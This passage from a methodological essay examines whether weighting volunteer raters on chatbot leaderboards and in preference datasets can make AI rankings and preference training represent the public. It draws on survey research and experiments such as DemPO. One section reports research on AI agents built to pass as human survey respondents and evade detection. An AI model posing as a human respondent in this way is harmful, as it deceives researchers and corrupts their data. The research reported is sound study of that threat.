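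*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* gives a reason to doubt the assumption. In late 2024, its researchers put the same questions about AI to 1,510 US adults from Prolific's "representative sample" option and 1,099 from Ipsos and other survey panels. Even after they weighted both samples to the census, the answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. For example, support for banning the development of sentient AI was 57 percent on Prolific and 66 percent on the other panels.

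The Prolific sample also had far more experience with AI. Sixty-four percent had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29 percent of the other sample, and 16 percent had no experience of them, compared with 48 percent. Yet the samples' answers would still have differed after adjusting for experience. The researchers combined answers into six indices, such as moral concern for AI and perceived threat, and tested how much of each gap age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI could explain. For two of the indices, these characteristics explained less than 8 percent of the gap. For the other four, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

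The other panels are not a reliable standard, because they too consist of people who signed up to take surveys, and the researchers filled them by quota. Questions about attitudes to AI also differ from choices between two responses, where some biases cancel. But if selection were ignorable given the census characteristics, the two weighted samples should have differed only by chance. They differed by more than that, so at least one was still biased.

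When building the weights for its New York survey, Gelman's team compared weighted estimates of citizenship, home ownership and income with census figures. A mismatch would have warned them that the sample did not fit the population. HUMAINE reports no such check, but its researchers could do one with education, or compare their raters' use of AI with a good national survey. Their 95.6 percent probability that the top-ranked model is the best accounts for the limited number of votes, but not for the possibility that people who never joined Prolific would have voted differently.

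## What has to be known about the raters and about the population?

HUMAINE's census weights would make its ranking valid for the public only under three conditions. Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues (2017), in *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys*, connect them with research on cause and effect, which has the same difficulty with patients who choose their own treatment. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, spells them out:

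- Selection is ignorable, because the researcher has recorded every characteristic related both to taking part and to the judgment.
- No kind of person with distinctive judgments is missing altogether.
- The mix of these characteristics matches the population, if necessary after weighting.

Random selection meets all three conditions on average, even if the researcher knows nothing about the population, but a volunteer site guarantees none of them.

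### How preference data can break the conditions

In symbols, ignorable selection means

P(takes part | judgment, characteristics) = P(takes part | characteristics).

Among people with the same known characteristics, whether someone takes part must be unrelated to the judgment they would give. Elliott and Valliant (2017) write in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* that this cannot be verified in most applications, because doing so would require answers from people who never gave any. They cite a study of Dutch online survey panels that had too many voters, Socialist Party supporters and heavy internet users, and too few churchgoers. On a chatbot leaderboard, the unrecorded trait might be a fondness for trying new software, which censuses don't measure.

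Matching the population's shares does not make selection ignorable. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses a panel of 145 PRISM raters who matched US adults on seven characteristics, including religion and education. But the panel came from the whole PRISM pool, so it included people from several parts of the world. Treating it as representative of US adults requires assuming, for example, that a British Protestant with a degree judges answers about gun control much as an American one does.

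People who never use AI are missing altogether from Arena's votes, because voting there involves using a chatbot. In the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults that February, 51 percent said they don't use chatbots. If model A wins 60 percent of users' votes, its share among all adults could be anywhere from 29 percent (0.49 × 60), if no non-users preferred A, to 80 percent, if all of them did. Weighting can't narrow this range without an assumption about non-users. The convenient assumption that they judge like users is doubtful, because 45 percent of them gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and such people may well prefer more cautious answers. Researchers who recruit and pay raters can avoid the problem by including people who have never tried a chatbot.

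A rare group is much less of a problem than an absent one. Mercer gives the example of a survey of Xbox users before the 2012 US election. Only 1 percent of its 345,000 respondents were 65 or over, but that was still about 3,400 people.

Elliott and Valliant break the chance of taking part in an online survey into four steps: having internet access, joining the panel, being drawn for the survey, and responding. The firm running the panel can work out the last two, but the chance of joining is hard to estimate. Arena doesn't draw anyone, so its equivalent is

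P(vote) = P(hears of the site) × P(joins) × P(compares models) × P(votes),

where each probability is for people who got through the step before. If any of these is zero for some kind of person, the whole product is zero, and no weight can bring that person back.

The population shares can be wrong too. HUMAINE sorted its American raters into Democrats, Republicans and independents. In the Pew Research Center data, 28 percent of adults call themselves Republicans, 27 percent Democrats, 30 percent independents and 15 percent something else. Most adults in the last two groups choose a party when asked which one they lean towards, leaving about 5 percent of all adults with neither. The correct share for "independents" could therefore be 45, 30 or 5 percent, depending on how the raters were asked.

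### Which variables are worth having?

Nobody can record everything about a rater. With two groups, the bias that weighting on a variable removes is

(group's share of raters − its share of the population) × (difference between the two groups' votes).

In the earlier example, younger people were over-represented by 30 percentage points and A's share of their votes was 20 points higher, so the bias was 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. If either factor is zero, there is no bias to remove.

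Little and Vartivarian set out the four possibilities in a two-by-two table. The version below adds figures for 1,000 raters from a population made up of two equal groups. If the variable is related to taking part, the raters split 80 to 20 between the groups instead of evenly. If it is related to the judgment, 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other choose A, instead of 50 percent of each.

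| The variable is related to | Bias, unweighted → weighted | Standard error, unweighted → weighted | Little and Vartivarian's rule for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 → 0 points | 1.58 → 1.58 points | no change |
| taking part only | 0 → 0 | 1.58 → 1.98 | rises |
| the judgment only | 0 → 0 | 1.58 → 1.55 | falls |
| both | 6 → 0 | 1.57 → 1.94 | falls |

In the last row, weighting makes the estimate less precise, which contradicts their rule. In their simulations, a variable with a "medium" association explained about 48 percent of the variation in the outcome, and one with a "high" association about 80 percent, but here age explains less than 3 percent of the variation in votes. The two age groups would have to differ by nearly 70 points before weighting reduced the variance. Few characteristics are likely to divide people that sharply over two chatbot answers, so the reason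 to weight preference data is to reduce bias.

Little and Vartivarian conclude that a variable should above all predict the outcome, and only secondarily who responds. Nguyen and Zhang, who studied two Norwegian surveys, likewise find that a closer link with the outcome is always useful, while the closest possible link with nonresponse is not necessarily helpful. This advice makes most sense for surveys small enough that chance accounts for much of the error. A leaderboard with a million votes gains almost nothing from a variable related only to the judgment, so it needs variables that are also related to who votes.

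Little and Vartivarian also warn that weighting can increase the bias. Suppose that an excess of young raters adds 6 points to A's share and an excess of programmers subtracts 5. The unweighted result is then 1 point too high. If the two effects are independent, weighting on age alone makes it 5 points too low.

An analyst can check both factors for any recorded variable by comparing the raters with the population and comparing how different groups of raters voted. The results will depend on the task, since political party could matter a lot for answers about abortion and not at all for answers about spreadsheet formulas. Mercer thinks the choice of variables probably matters more than anything else, and that demographics are "probably not enough".

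### Where do the population totals come from?

Finding the population totals is a separate task from weighting. Caughey et al. (2020), in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, treat it as a step that comes before weighting and may draw on several sources.

For basic demographics in the United States, Elliott and Valliant recommend the American Community Survey, a government survey of about 3.5 million households. It is large enough to provide joint counts, such as the number of women aged 45 to 54 with a degree. Other characteristics require other surveys. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* used the American Community Survey for age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and marital status, and a Pew survey for religion. The paper matched each characteristic separately, so it didn't need joint counts.

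Several official bodies now measure AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers use at work. In Britain, the government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its own figure in *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) covers the European Union.

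| Source | Population | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | ever using an AI chatbot | 49% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | US workers | using AI on the job for any of 11 tasks | 55% |
| DSIT, November 2025 to March 2026 | UK, aged 16 and over | generative AI in the last three months | 59% |
| Ofcom | UK adults | using AI tools such as ChatGPT | 54% |
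| Eurostat, 2025 | EU, aged 16 to 74 | generative AI in the last three months | 33% |

In the EU, 64 percent of people aged 16 to 24 used AI, compared with 7 percent of those aged 65 to 74. The share was 49 percent among people with a high level of education and 22 percent among those with little or none. Weighting on age and education will therefore correct part of an imbalance in AI use, but people of the same age and education can still differ a lot in how much they use it.

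How often people use chatbots is probably more informative than whether they use them at all, since everyone on a chatbot site does. The Pew survey found that 16 percent of US adults used one at least several times a day, 8 percent about once a day, 10 percent several times a week and 15 percent less often. Among users, 86 percent searched for information, 51 percent used chatbots for fun and 42 percent sought medical advice. These figures count someone who asks one medical question a year the same as someone who asks one every day, so they can't serve as targets for the mix of prompts.

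Joint counts of AI use and demographics are harder to get from published tables, but researchers can compute them from individual survey records. The U.S. Census Bureau announced such records, collected from about 30,000 households in June 2025, in *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026).

Surveys also provide population totals for attitudes. Sixteen percent of US adults expect AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be positive and 40 percent expect it to be negative, according to the Pew Research Center. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics found that 36 percent of adults in Great Britain agreed that AI would benefit them. A site could ask its raters one of these survey questions to find out whether they are unusually enthusiastic about AI. It should ask before a rater's first comparison, because a good or bad experience on the site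 could change the answer.

None of these surveys is a perfect standard. Only about 21 percent of adults at the addresses in DSIT's sample responded, and people who care about technology may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Elliott and Valliant warn that bias in a poor reference sample carries over into the weights.

### Why must the questions match?

Survey estimates of AI use can vary widely with the wording of the question. The Pew Research Center asked the same adults how often they "interact with" AI and how often they use a chatbot. 36 percent said they interact with AI at least several times a day, while 16 percent said they use a chatbot that often. Many people presumably thought of search engines, phones and social media when they answered the broader question.

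Choosing the wrong question as the target could reverse a ranking. Suppose that 60 percent of a site's raters use chatbots several times a day, and that A wins 60 percent of their votes and 45 percent of everyone else's. With the chatbot question as the target, A's weighted share is 47.4 percent (0.16 × 60 + 0.84 × 45). With the broader question, it is 50.4 percent, and A appears more popular.

Figures that look alike can also measure different things. Twenty-four percent of US adults use a chatbot at least about once a day. The U.S. Census Bureau also reports 24 percent for daily use, but its figure is the share of workplace AI users who used AI at work every day in the previous week. They make up about 13 percent of all workers. The bureau's definition of AI also includes voice recognition and machine learning. The European indicator covers more than chatbots too, since Our World in Data's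 *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026) lists the image generator Midjourney as an example.

The answer categories need to match as well. PRISM recorded whether people used language models every day, week or month, while Pew's respondents could choose "several times a week" or "less often". A PRISM rater who answered "every week" might belong in either of those Pew categories. The analyst would have to merge the categories into people who use chatbots daily and people who don't, which discards much of the detail.

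The dates of the ratings and the population data matter because chatbot use is growing quickly. In early 2024, 23 percent of US adults had ever used ChatGPT, and a year later 34 percent had. By February 2026, 44 percent said they use it. Daily users in 2023 were early adopters, so weighting them to represent today's daily users would assume that the two groups have the same tastes.

The simplest solution is to copy the questions and answer options for a preference dataset from a good national survey. Pew, for example, measured chatbot use by asking whether people "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", then how often. Waiting for official surveys to adopt better questions is less promising. NTIA's *2025 Internet Use Survey Information Collection* (2025) describes 61 questions that this US agency wanted to add to a large government survey. NTIA has turned down requests for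 extra questions because response rates were falling and the Census Bureau wanted shorter interviews.

Asking raters and the population identical questions doesn't help if people give false answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) says that corrections for selection bias are reliable only if the responses are accurate. If a paid rater falsely claims to be a doctor to qualify for a task, the correction would give that rater the weight meant for doctors.

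### What do public datasets record?

Arena's public releases lack demographics, so nobody outside the company can use them to weight its raters. In the 2025 data, a returning user gets a new identifier for each session, so repeat voters are harder to identify than in the older data, and counting each person equally is also impossible. Caoui counts 106,134 comparisons from 49,382 users in 2024, or about 2.1 each, and 135,634 comparisons from 115,372 identifiers in 2025, or about 1.2 each. Because the identifiers changed, the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people became less active.

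98 percent of OpenAssistant's volunteers didn't answer its demographic survey, so the survey can't supply weights for them. PRISM is one of the few public preference datasets that link judgments to detailed demographics, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. HUMAINE's public data also include age, ethnicity and politics.

### What does it cost to ask?

A few optional personal questions would probably not drive many raters away from a site, though they could deter some of the people who are already missing. Privacy is a common worry among people who don't use AI tools, but it is seldom their main reason. In the Pew Research Center survey, where respondents could name several major reasons for not using chatbots, 54 percent of non-users cited concern about their personal information. When Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason, only 7 percent chose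 privacy and security, while 64 percent saw no need for the tools. Fewer than 0.5 percent of Pew's respondents skipped the questions about chatbot use, though these people had already joined a survey panel.

A "prefer not to say" option respects raters' privacy but complicates the weighting, because no census counts how many people would refuse to tell a chatbot site their age. PRISM set no quota for this answer. Dropping the raters who choose it assumes that they vote like everyone else. If 10 percent refuse and A's share of their votes is 20 points lower than among the other raters, dropping them raises A's overall share by 2 points. It seems better to keep them and weight them on the questions they did answer.

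Publishing the answers could also reveal who the raters are. Adding the 50 US states to the earlier raking example turns its 200 combinations of age, gender, education and AI use into 10,000. In a dataset of 10,000 raters, many would be the only one with their combination, and their conversations may contain further clues to their identity. A company could keep the characteristics private and publish only a weight for each vote. Outsiders could then reproduce the weighted ranking, but they couldn't choose a different target population or check whether the weights were sensible.

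### A short list of fields

Every dataset should have a random identifier that stays with a rater across sessions, because without it nobody can tell fifty raters from one rater with fifty votes. It should also record the rater's country, since population totals are national. Beyond that, these fields seem the most useful:

| Field | Related to taking part? | Related to the judgment? | Source of totals |
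|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Yes. 7% of Showdown's users are 55 or over, compared with 37% of US adults. | Yes. HUMAINE's rankings shifted most by age. | census |
| Frequency of chatbot use | Yes. Non-users can't vote on a chatbot site. | Probably, but few datasets allow a test. | Pew Research Center |
| Work in software | Yes. About a quarter of Arena's users work in it. | Yes, for coding. Engineers rated some Claude models higher than others did. | official employment surveys |
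| Education | Yes. Showdown's users are highly educated. | Unknown, but cheap to test. | census |
| Gender | Yes, on some sites. 89% of OpenAssistant's survey respondents were men. | Partly. Men and women raised different topics in PRISM. | census |
| Attitude to AI | Probably. People who like AI have more reason to join. | Unknown. | Pew Research Center, Office for National Statistics |

Party and religion are worth asking about when the prompts concern politics or morals, but otherwise the questions are sensitive and have little benefit. Whether to ask about ethnicity is harder to decide, because it mattered least in HUMAINE's rankings, but PRISM's all-white US panels left non-white people worse off. A site's operators would have no way to notice such an effect if they never asked about ethnicity.

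## How much bias does weighting remove when the true answer is known?

Measuring how much bias weighting removes requires the true answer from another source. Pollsters sometimes have one, such as an election result or the CDC's vaccination count. No such record exists for people's preferences between AI responses, so the best evidence on how well weighting would work for them comes from polls where the true answer is known.

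### Polling an election on the Xbox

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, asked users of the Xbox games console how they would vote in the 2012 US presidential election. Over 45 days, 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters. Without correction, the answers implied a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won 52 percent of the votes cast for the two main candidates.

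The researchers corrected the answers with MRP, using sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Combining these characteristics gives 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents. The researchers took each cell's share of the population from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Obama's share was off by 0.6 percentage points, and the errors for individual states averaged 2.5 points. For women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, the estimate was 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the 2012 exit poll.

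The correction is impressive for such a lopsided sample, but it covers only one election. The researchers also published their analysis after they knew the result, although they used population data from before the election.

They also had unusually good auxiliary variables, because most people vote for the same party as last time. Suppose that two parties split the last election evenly and each will keep 90 percent of its voters, so the next result will also be even. If only 35 percent of the volunteers voted Democratic last time, the unweighted estimate for the Democrats is 38 percent (0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × 10), and weighting on past vote corrects it to 50 percent. If the Democrats who volunteer are more loyal than other Democrats, and 95 percent of them will stay, the weighted estimate is 52.5 percent. Selection is then no longer ignorable, but the remaining error is small because past vote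 predicts the next vote so well.

In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues used the Xbox data to study the large swings most polls showed during the campaign. They found that campaign events changed who answered the survey more than how people intended to vote. Weighting on demographics alone did not correct this adequately, but adding party, ideology and past vote did. A leaderboard could show a similar false swing if a new model's release brought its fans to the site for a few weeks.

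### Twenty-four questions with official answers

Mercer and colleagues tested weighting on a much wider range of questions in their Pew Research Center study. In 2016 they surveyed over 30,000 people from three opt-in panels, which people sign up for themselves. They compared the answers to 24 questions, on subjects such as voting, volunteering, income, smoking and tablet use, with results from high-quality federal surveys. Before weighting, the average bias was 8.4 percentage points. Half of the estimates were off by less than 4 points, but the share of people who said they had voted in 2014 was 32 points too high.

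The researchers tried raking, propensity weighting and matching. For matching, they drew 1,500 people from a dataset built to resemble the US population, paired each with the most similar volunteer, and discarded the unmatched volunteers. They applied each method twice, first using age, sex, education, ethnicity and region, then adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity. The table gives the average bias that remained. Where it shows a range, the lower figure comes from larger samples.

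| | Demographics only | Demographics and politics |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 8.4 points | 8.4 points |
| Raking | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 6.4–6.7 |
| Matching | 7.5–7.9 | 6.0–7.3 |

Raking on demographics removed about 8 percent of the bias, and even the best result removed only about 30 percent. Adding the political variables reduced the bias by another 1.4 points on average, while switching to a more complex method never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points.

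The figure for demographics probably understates how much bias weighting could remove for a site like Arena. The panel companies had already used demographic quotas, so the weights had less imbalance to correct. The Xbox survey had no quotas, and much of its error came from age and sex.

The political variables helped most with questions about politics. On voting and contacting officials, they reduced the average bias from about 19 points to 10.6. They made little difference to questions about family and household.

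Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The volunteers were more educated than the public but also poorer, and the share whose household had received food stamps was 13 percentage points too high. Correcting the education imbalance gave more weight to the less educated volunteers, who tended to be even poorer. In a talk for the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2017), Mercer cited an earlier test in which weighting increased the error in 12 of 17 online samples.

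### Does MRP do better than raking?

In *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), Gelman objected to one of the study's conclusions. He agreed that the choice of variables matters most, but argued that complex methods such as MRP are useful because they let analysts adjust for more variables.

Pew then compared MRP with raking on the four questions with the largest biases, using the same variables for both methods (*Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls*). For the whole country, the two methods removed the same amount of bias. For Hispanic adults, MRP removed 12 points more bias than raking on voting in 2012, 11 more on voting in 2014, and 6 more on both volunteering and tablet use.

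Most of MRP's advantage over raking seems to come from how it handles voter registration. In one panel, registered voters were over-represented by 17 points overall and by 36 points among Hispanic respondents. Raking corrected the registration rate for the whole sample but left the rate among Hispanic respondents 14 points too high. MRP corrected registration within each group, and raking came much closer to MRP once the analysts also raked on registration within each group.

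MRP's performance also depends on the question. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested it on more opinions than earlier studies had. They used it to estimate opinion in each US state from national surveys of about 1,500 people, and the estimates' accuracy varied greatly from opinion to opinion. Some variation is expected because characteristics such as a state's past vote predict views on some subjects much better than on others.

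Buttice and Highton add that without the true values, it is hard to tell from a single survey whether its MRP estimates are accurate. Analysts of preference data never have the true values, so MRP's success in elections is weak evidence that it would work for, say, judgments about medical advice.

### Are probability panels still better?

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three opt-in samples from 2021 with three panels recruited from random samples of addresses. Each sample had about 5,000 people, and all six received the same kind of weights. On 28 questions with official answers, the average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the address-recruited panels.

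The opt-in samples did much worse for some groups. Their average error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for both groups on the probability panels. However, the probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples were within 3 points.

Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both kinds of survey, argue against generalizing from this comparison in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*. They point out that the three opt-in samples used simple quotas, that two drew on marketplaces that combine many sources, and that better methods exist. They also argue that probability samples now depend heavily on who agrees to take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 percent for its June 2026 survey,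 after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

Probability and opt-in samples can be similarly accurate. In a comparison of 2024 election polls, probability samples were 0.9 points more accurate overall, but opt-in samples were 1 point more accurate among pollsters that met certain standards of transparency.

Enns and Marshall are right that three suppliers can't represent every opt-in survey, and that random selection doesn't guarantee a good sample when so few people respond. But these points don't offer much reassurance about volunteer preference data, because Arena doesn't use even simple quotas, and the more careful opt-in surveys that Enns and Marshall defend depend on knowing a lot about their respondents.

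### People who give false answers

Part of the error in opt-in surveys comes from people who answer carelessly or dishonestly to collect a reward. In Pew's 2021 comparison, 8 percent of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent on the probability panels. The share was 15 percent among opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 and 19 percent among those who said they were Hispanic. Many of the people who gave these "yes" answers probably also lied about their age or ethnicity, perhaps to qualify for more surveys.

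False answers can greatly exaggerate rare opinions. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* reports that 3 percent of the same age group agreed with the statement in a probability panel. In another opt-in survey, 12 percent of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

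Weighting takes such answers at face value, so researchers have to identify these people first. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of doing so on a survey of 11,114 people from November 2024:

- Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10 percent claimed to have done. They flagged 18 percent of the sample.
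- A commercial screening service flagged nearly half, mostly for poor answers to an open question.
- Voter file matching kept only people whose name and address matched a record in a database of voters. It excluded 64 percent.

Mercer measured quality partly by how often people favored an answer because it came first in the list. Moving an answer from last to first raised its share by an average of 7 points before screening, 3 after the trap questions and 4 after the commercial service. Matching to the voter file increased the effect to 9 points, because it mostly excluded honest people who preferred not to give their address.

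Screening also made the estimate of the election result less accurate. Before screening, the weighted sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 percent each, close to the true result of 50 to 48 for Trump. Screening with trap questions moved the estimate to a 3-point lead for Harris, screening with the commercial service to a 6-point lead, and screening with the voter file to a 7-point lead. Harris's supporters were apparently over-represented among the honest respondents, while dishonest ones tended to say they had voted for the winner. These two errors had nearly canceled out in the unscreened sample. An estimate can match the known answer by luck, which is a good reason to test weights on many questions.

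How this applies to preference data depends on why people take part. Arena doesn't pay for votes, so its visitors have no financial reason to rush, but Prolific's workers do. If a site randomizes the order of the two responses, a rater who always picks the one on the left moves every win rate towards 50 percent. If 18 percent of votes came from such raters, a model that should win 60 percent of its comparisons would win 58.2 percent (0.82 × 60 + 0.18 × 50). This narrows the gaps between models but doesn't change their ranking. A shared habit of picking the longer response without reading it would do more harm, because it could change the ranking too.

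### Answers written by AI

The newest concern is that AI systems will take surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could answer survey questions like a person and evade detection. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A*, the center's Courtney Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Pew's own panelists receive fewer than two surveys a month and about $11 for each, so someone using AI to cheat would earn very little there.

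So far, there is little evidence that AI chatbots often answer online surveys. Gordon and colleagues tested 13 suppliers of online respondents in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the suppliers, and about 16 percent of 400 responses from the thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than modern chatbots.

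Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and two of the researchers work there. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector. In a trial, it correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the detector would identify an agent designed to evade it.

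People who ask a chatbot for help with their answers are a separate and probably larger problem. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often confuse this with fully automated survey-taking, which is much harder to sustain on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. A lab that contributed to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) repeatedly saw clear signs of AI help, in up to 45 percent of submissions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work.

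Choosing between two responses takes only a click, so raters have less reason to seek help than people who must write an essay. But a rater who has to compare two long technical answers, or justify a choice in writing, might well ask a chatbot. The dataset would then record the chatbot's choice as the rater's, and weighting would count it as the view of, say, a 60-year-old woman without a degree.

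### What could replace past vote?

Past vote is useful to pollsters because it is the same kind of choice as the one they want to predict, election officials publish the totals, and most people can report their own vote. Its value can change over time, though. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that earlier research had found that weighting on past vote could make polls less accurate. Pew began doing it only in June 2025, after its polls had again underestimated support for Trump. The change moved Pew's estimates by less than half a point on average, largely because Pew already weighted on party.

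The closest existing equivalent for AI responses may be the chatbot a person normally uses. It reflects an earlier choice between competing products, and national surveys can measure it. But people also choose a chatbot because it is free, their employer pays for it or it came with their phone. People who use no chatbot have made no such choice. Attitudes to AI, which Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* covers, are another candidate, but nobody has shown that they predict which of two responses a person will prefer.

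A better option would be to create the missing variable. Researchers could show a few fixed pairs of responses to both a probability sample of the public and every volunteer, then weight the volunteers so that their choices match the sample's. Each pair could test one taste, such as whether people prefer the same content as a list or as paragraphs.

In the earlier example, model A writes in lists and wins 58 percent of the votes instead of 50 because 70 percent of the volunteers like lists, compared with half of the public. Suppose that people who like lists choose the list in a test pair 80 percent of the time, and everyone else does so 20 percent of the time. Weighting volunteers by their choice in one test pair reduces A's share only to 55.4 percent, because a single choice is a poor measure of taste. Weighting them by the format they chose more often across five test pairs reduces it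 to 52.0 percent.

The public's choices would be fairly cheap to measure. Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, which would be precise enough here, although the panel's low response rate could bias the totals. The volunteers' time is the bigger obstacle. Chatbot Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average, so five test pairs would have more than doubled the work for a typical visitor. The weights would also correct only for the tastes that the pairs tested, so a pair about lists would not help correct a comparison that depends on how cautious a medical answer should be.

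## Does reweighting the raters change the model that is trained?

Anyone can calculate in advance how far a weight will move a survey estimate. Training is less predictable, because a model has to learn from the weighted votes and then answer prompts that nobody voted on. The usual method multiplies the loss on each vote, which measures how badly the model fits that vote, by the vote's weight:

weighted loss = Σ (w × loss on the vote) / Σ w.

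Doubling a vote's weight doubles its contribution to the gradient at a given training step, but only a few experiments have tested whether reweighting brings the finished model closer to the public's preferences.

### Copying the missing judgments

Eckman and colleagues ran a controlled simulation. They started with 3,000 tweets, each judged by real people 12 times for offensive language and 12 times for hate speech. From these judgments they simulated a population with two equally common types of rater. If a share p of the real raters called a tweet offensive, type A raters do so with probability p − β and type B raters with probability p + β, both limited to between 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.30.

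| Pool | Type A judgments per tweet | Type B judgments per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected | 6 | 3, each included twice |

When β is 0.30, the pool of six and three understates by 10 percentage points the share of people who find a typical tweet offensive. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each pool and averaged the results of five training runs.

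The correction worked for offensive language. The models trained on the unbalanced pools were poorly calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities did not match the share of people who take offense, and their calibration got worse as β grew. Copying the type B judgments brought calibration back to about the level of the representative pool. Eckman and colleagues compare only the averages over all tweets in one version of the paper, but in another they compare predictions tweet by tweet and find the same pattern.

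The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no labels, barely differed between the pools. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 80 to 70 percent, its label is still "yes", so the F1 score stays the same. Developers could miss a similar change in a reward model if they only check how often it scores the winning response higher.

Copying brought no clear gain for hate speech, which was rare. For middling values of β, the models from the unbalanced pools even looked better calibrated than the one from the representative pool. This was probably due in part to how calibration was measured, because the researchers compared predictions with the real raters' original rate, not the simulated population's rate. If none of the real raters called a tweet hate speech and β is 0.2, type A raters never call it hate speech and type B raters do so 20 percent of the time. The simulated population's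 rate is then 10 percent, but the unbalanced pool's rate of 6.7 percent looks more accurate because it is closer to the original rate of zero. This problem cannot arise on ambiguous tweets, where between 40 and 60 percent of the real raters had said yes, and there the corrected pool did show signs of improvement.

The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers weighted on the true cause of the disagreement. They knew the type of every simulated rater, and the types differed in nothing else. Real datasets record age or education instead. Suppose that 70 percent of type A people and 30 percent of type B people have a degree. Weighting the unbalanced pool on degrees would lower type A's share of the judgments only from 67 to 64 percent, when it should be 50 percent.

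### A lottery for panels

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells test weighting on real raters, using PRISM's conversations and demographic records. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), borrows an algorithm that organizers of citizens' assemblies use to pick members by lot.

The organizer first sets quotas. Here they covered seven characteristics, including age and religion, and each group's share could miss its US target by up to a tenth. Many panels can satisfy such quotas. The algorithm assigns each panel a probability so that the lowest chance any person has of being picked is as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same chance. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 of PRISM's 1,394 usable raters.

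DemPO offers two ways to train. The "hard" version draws one panel and discards everyone else's votes. The "soft" version keeps all the votes and uses each rater's chance of selection, π, as a weight. If L is the average loss on one rater's own comparisons, then

hard loss = (1/145) × Σ L, over the 145 panel members,

soft loss = (1/145) × Σ (π × L), over all 1,394 raters.

Because each rater's L is an average, a rater with a hundred comparisons counts no more than an equally weighted rater with ten. A rater with a 30 percent chance of selection appears on panels whose probabilities add up to 0.3. Averaging the hard loss over the lottery therefore multiplies that rater's L by 0.3, as the soft loss does.

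The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using DPO. They compared both versions of DemPO with unweighted training on all raters, training on PRISM's representative US sample, and no preference training. They tested the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on for *Collective Constitutional AI*. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers, repeating each ranking five times with the answers in random order.

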